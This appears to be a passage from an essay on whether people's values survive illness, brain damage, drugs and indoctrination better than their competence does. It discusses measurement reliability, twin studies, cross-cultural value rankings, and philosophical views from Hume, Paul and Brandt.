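Suppose an illness shifts a group's values and its memory by 0.5 SD each. On a values scale with a reliability of 0.6, the shift appears as 0.5 × √0.6, or about 0.39 SD. On a memory test with a reliability of 0.9, it appears as 0.5 × √0.9, or about 0.47 SD. Researchers comparing patients with an equal number of healthy people would need about 210 participants in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift on the values scale, and about 140 on the memory test. Many of the patient studies had fewer than 50.

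Illness can make this worse, because confused patients answer less consistently. If the values scale has a reliability of 0.6 among healthy people and 0.4 among patients, a true shift of 0.5 SD appears as about 0.35 SD. *A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) describes a correction that divides the observed difference by the square root of the reliability. If reliability is 0.6 in both groups, the observed difference is 0.39, and dividing it by √0.6 gives 0.5. But this works only if researchers know the questionnaire's reliability among the people they are studying, and for patients they often do not.

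Noise alone still cannot explain a large gap between changes in competence and changes in values. If a values scale has a reliability of 0.6 and a competence test 0.9, a change in competence looks only about 1.2 times as big as an equal change in values. For it to look twice as big, the competence test would have to be four times as reliable, say 0.8 against 0.2. Values scales are rarely that unreliable. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliabilities between 0.59 and 0.87 for the 19 values in Schwartz's newer questionnaire. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups. Humility did worse in a large Chinese sample, with a reliability below 0.50 in most age groups (*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*).

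Tests of competence are not always more reliable than measures of values. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 255 students 24 tests of attention, memory, reasoning and other abilities twice, two weeks apart. The tests had adequate to high reliability, and combining several tests of one ability gave highly reliable estimates. Self-control is harder to measure. *Convergent Validity of Experimental Cognitive Tests in a Large Community Sample* cites a pooled reliability of just 0.34 for the stop-signal task, in which people have to hold back a response they have already begun to make. At that reliability, a true change of 0.5 SD would appear as about 0.29 SD, so a study that used this task could understate the damage to competence more than the change in values. Questionnaires about self-control tend to be more reliable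 than such tasks, according to *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study*, but the two methods agree poorly.

Tests can also miss damage because they are too easy. *The assessment of executive function abilities in healthy and neurodegenerative aging* describes a task on which people averaged 97.8 per cent, and warns that a good score on one task does not prove the underlying ability is unimpaired. Values scales can similarly miss a change when ratings are already high and have little room to rise. This may have happened in Ukraine, where people already rated security highly before the invasion.

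### Approved answers

A more serious objection to self-reports is that their errors may not be random. A patient who claims to value kindness but doesn't could give the same answers every week. The questionnaire would then look reliable, and dividing by the square root of its reliability would not correct the error. If illness often removes concern but leaves knowledge of norms intact, questionnaires will show values persisting when they have not.

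Schwartz replies that the values people report correlate with how they behave. This is more convincing for healthy people, who usually both know social norms and care about them, than for patients who may do one without the other, such as those with frontotemporal dementia.

People tend to exaggerate change when asked how they have changed, as they seem to have done when describing the effects of psilocybin or trauma. Asking them what they value may instead hide change. Relatives' reports have a different bias, because people tend to assume that everyone has a good true self.

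Costly choices are a fairer test. For example, researchers could have patients divide real money between themselves and a stranger before brain tumour surgery and again a year later, and test their memory and planning on the same days. They would also need to check that patients still understood the task, since misunderstanding the rules can look like generosity or greed.

### Stability without any damage

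In ordinary life, competence changes no more than values do. If anything, people's rankings relative to one another are more stable on cognitive tests. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies of 87,408 people and estimated a correlation of 0.76 between 20-year-olds' scores and their scores five years later. It also cites Scottish studies in which intelligence at age 11 correlated 0.67 with intelligence 59 years later. Among the German peace activists, the correlations for values were between 0.48 and 0.69 after only three and a half years.

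Measurement error explains part of this gap. Dividing the activists' figures by 0.75, the six-week correlation found with other values questionnaires, gives a true stability of between 0.64 and 0.92. Assuming a reliability of 0.9 for the cognitive tests raises their figure to 0.84, within that range. These corrections are rough, but they give no reason to think values are naturally steadier than competence. Where competence suffers more, the cause must be something about the damage.

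### Inherited differences

Genes may be one reason values last. Twin studies estimate their influence by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' scores for benevolence correlate 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores correlate 0.3. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in scores. Growing up in the same family accounts for another 10 per cent. The remaining half comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error.

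*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Shared family environment generally had a weaker effect, while experiences that twins did not share contributed to every value.

These estimates may be too high if identical twins influence each other more than fraternal twins do. *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026) found a version of this problem in data on American twins' earnings. The part of earnings that depends on which firm employs a person seemed much less heritable once the researchers left out twins who worked at the same firm. Identical twins who talk every evening might similarly come to attend the same church and share the same opinion of tradition.

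Families may also shape specific attitudes more than they shape broad values. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a study of twins and their families, finds that parents pass on authoritarian attitudes through the environment as well as genes. It finds no such effect of parents on support for hierarchy between groups.

Even a highly heritable value could change. Height is highly heritable, but average height has risen greatly in many countries as children's diets improved. Inheritance also can't easily explain why values would survive damage better than competence, because competence is heritable too. Breit and colleagues cite research in which genes account for up to 75 per cent of the stability of cognitive abilities in adulthood. Inherited temperament might draw people back towards their old priorities after a shock, but a disease can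 destroy the parts of the brain that temperament depends on.

### Priorities that most societies share

Values may also persist because nearly everyone around a person shares them. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared average value priorities in 13 roughly representative national samples, and in samples of teachers from 56 countries and students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average, self-direction and universalism came next, and power ranked last. Within each set, the typical national sample correlated about 0.9 with the average of the others.

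Most of the exceptions were African samples. Teachers and students in the black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Unreliable answers in a few samples may partly explain this. But the African student samples correlated on average 0.94 with one another and 0.73 with the worldwide order, so they seem to share a different set of priorities.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common order of values reflects what groups need to function. Most of all, people have to cooperate with those close to them, so parents teach benevolence early and often. Groups also need members who work, solve problems, and satisfy enough of their own desires to keep contributing. Universalism matters mainly when people deal with outsiders, and Schwartz and Bardi point out that it can threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict. That fits what happened in Israel,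 where concern for everyone's welfare fell most among those who felt in greatest danger.

If this explanation is right, a person who recovers from psychosis or escapes from an armed group returns to people who still reward kindness and punish cruelty. But the explanation is hard to test, because we can describe almost any common value, after the fact, as useful to society.

Widespread agreement also makes individuals look more stable than they are. The typical Dutch adult's ranking of values correlated 0.70 with their own ranking twelve years later. But two Dutch strangers would also tend to have similar rankings, since most people put caring for others near the top and power near the bottom, so some of the 0.70 comes from what Dutch people have in common. Researchers would have to subtract the national average to find out how well individuals keep the priorities that set them apart.

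### Other people's help

Families and communities can also help a value persist by giving people a way to act on it. Dr B had lost much of his memory, but he could still live by his commitment to science because a psychologist gave him a part in a study. Former child soldiers in Sierra Leone whose neighbours came to accept them were generally doing about as well years later as those accepted from the start. American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam mostly stayed off it after they came home.

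Surroundings can also weaken a value. Leijen and colleagues list three sources of value change in adults that Schwartz had proposed, which are physical decline with age, personal events such as marriage or retirement, and events that affect a whole society, such as war or economic crisis. Many of these change what a person has to deal with every day. A woman who retires from a competitive firm may care less about achievement after a few years in which nobody has promoted or outranked her.

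But support could preserve good conduct without preserving the value behind it. A man might share his harvest only because his cousins expect it. If he keeps sharing after moving to a city where nobody knows him, he probably holds the value himself. The ten cases mostly concern people who stayed in supportive communities or returned to them, so we cannot tell from them whether support preserved people's values or only their conduct. We could learn more by following people who move somewhere with different expectations.

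### Why damage rarely creates a new aim

Brain damage may impair a person's skills more easily than it gives them new values. Almost any disruption can spoil a skill that depends on many steps, such as cooking a meal. Random damage is very unlikely to give the cook a coherent new aim, because it would have to change what she notices, what she enjoys, what she thinks worth defending and how she spends her time, all in the same direction.

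This explains the rarity of wholly new aims better than genes or neighbours do. It also correctly predicts that organised influences change aims more effectively than injuries do. Unlike injuries, which are random, schools, armed groups and religions repeat the same message in lessons, ceremonies and punishments. Nazi schooling provides the clearest examples of new convictions shared by many people.

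Damage can still remove existing values, as when frontotemporal dementia takes away concern for others without putting anything in its place. Damage or drugs can also change the balance between values that a person already has. A dopamine drug does not have to create an interest in gambling if the person already enjoyed an occasional trip to the casino. It may only have to strengthen that interest until the person organises their life around it. Some apparently new goals could arise this way.

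### Hume on belief and desire

The distinction between competence and values resembles one that David Hume drew in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought that beliefs represent how things are, but that passions, including desires, represent nothing and so cannot be true or false. In his view, a passion can conflict with reason only if it depends on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work. He concluded that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch a finger makes no mistake of reasoning.

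If Hume was right, reasoning well should not guarantee that a person cares about anyone. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with ventromedial damage are evidence for this. They can say what is right, and apparently believe it, but they lack the usual motivation to do it. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that these patients mostly judge invented cases in a laboratory, and may not be able to judge what they themselves ought to do in a real quarrel. If so, they never make the moral judgement that is supposed to leave them unmoved.

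The philosopher John McDowell rejected Hume's picture. He held that a kind person sees a friend's distress as a reason to help, and that seeing it that way is enough to move her. On his view, someone who notices the tears but is unmoved has not fully understood the situation. If a patient with frontotemporal dementia knows his wife is grieving and does not care, a follower of Hume would say he has lost a motive. A follower of McDowell could say he has lost the ability to appreciate her grief, which would be a loss of competence. Frontotemporal dementia, the main counterexample among the diseases, would then support the view that disease damages competence more than values.

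Experiments are unlikely to settle this, because both sides can accept the same facts about what the patient knows, feels and does. But the Humean description is more useful for deciding how to help him, because it distinguishes patients who will comfort their wives once somebody explains the situation from those who will not.

Hume's distinction implies that belief and desire can each change without the other, but not that either is more fragile. We need the evidence about dementia, drugs and depression to determine which of them a particular kind of harm affects.

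### Whether persistent values are innate

The fact that values survive so much does not prove that they are innate. Nativists about morality, such as Marc Hauser in *Moral Minds* (2006), argue that humans are born with principles for judging right and wrong, much as Noam Chomsky argued that they are born with principles of grammar. Some of the evidence for this view comes from a 2007 study of infants by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, who reported that most reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. A much larger replication by laboratories around the world later found that only about half of infants chose the helper, as expected by chance.

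The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people learn morality by using abilities that evolved for other purposes, including emotion, imitation and an understanding of other minds. A child whose parents scold him for hitting comes to feel bad about it and later calls it wrong. Prinz accepts that every society has some rules against harming people, but thinks these rules differ greatly in whom they protect. Any group that lives together would have to invent rules of this kind, so finding them everywhere does not prove they are innate.

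The cases of early damage fit a learning account fairly well. Some children who seemed unable to learn from scolding, and some who had nobody to teach them, grew up with less concern for others. A nativist can answer that an innate capacity also needs a working brain and some experience to develop, just as a child with an innate capacity for grammar has to hear people speak. The cases therefore count against the view that concern for others develops regardless of brain damage or upbringing, which few nativists hold.

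The persistence of values does not help to decide between the two accounts, because learned traits can also persist. Adults rarely forget their first language, for example, even though they had to learn it. The twin studies do not help much either, because they explain differences between people, while nativists are trying to explain what people have in common. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers for genetic reasons, but most differences in the number of fingers adults have come from accidents.

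### Choosing an experience that may change one's values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone can rationally choose an experience that will change what they care about. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but they now have a vampire's tastes. You cannot know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and you cannot tell whether to judge the choice by the preferences you have or by those you would acquire. Paul thinks having a child raises the same difficulties.

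Taking psilocybin or a dopamine drug may change the priorities by which a person later judges the decision to take it. If the man on ropinirole who began paying for sex says he is glad to have changed, he is judging the drug by priorities it may have given him, so his approval cannot show that his earlier self should have agreed to take it.

If broad values usually persist, this problem is less common than the vampire example suggests. Someone who cares about her family can often expect to still care about them after an illness or a frightening experience, so she can use her present values to plan for it. Paul's other difficulty remains, because the person may still have no idea what the experience will be like. The usual persistence of values is also little help to people facing frontotemporal dementia, or to parents choosing a school that will form a child's values for the first time.

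Paul suggests that people in this position can decide whether they want to discover who they would become. That is reasonable for someone choosing whether to have a child, but it seems less so for a patient whose new priorities might ruin other people, since his family would also have to live with who he became.

### Why a lasting value may still be a bad one

Germans born in the 1930s were still more likely than others to be committed antisemites half a century after the Nazi schools closed. Nobody would think better of their antisemitism because it had lasted, so we can't tell whether people ought to have a value just from how long they keep it.

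The fact that a value survives a stroke or a famine also doesn't show that the value is right. A value may survive brain damage because it depends on a part of the brain that the damage missed, and this would be just as true of cruelty as of kindness.

Whether a value survives criticism is more relevant. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly considering all the relevant facts. A prejudice that depends on false claims about Jews might fail this test, but a father's love for his daughter would probably pass. However, some terrible values might pass too. R. M. Hare had earlier described a fanatical Nazi who sincerely accepts that he should be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. Learning more facts and imagining himself as the victim would not necessarily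 change his mind.

Agreement across societies does not settle whether a value is good either. If Schwartz and Bardi are right that people everywhere prize benevolence because groups need it, people would prize it even if there were no further moral truth about kindness. Benevolence may be good because it helps people live together, but that argument depends on its effects and would be equally strong if the value were new or easily lost.

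How long someone has held a value is better evidence of whether it is really theirs than of whether it is good for them. When a patient can no longer speak for herself, her family may reasonably give more weight to a conviction she held for forty years than to one she expressed for a week, because they are trying to work out what she would choose. She could still have been wrong all that time about what was good for her.
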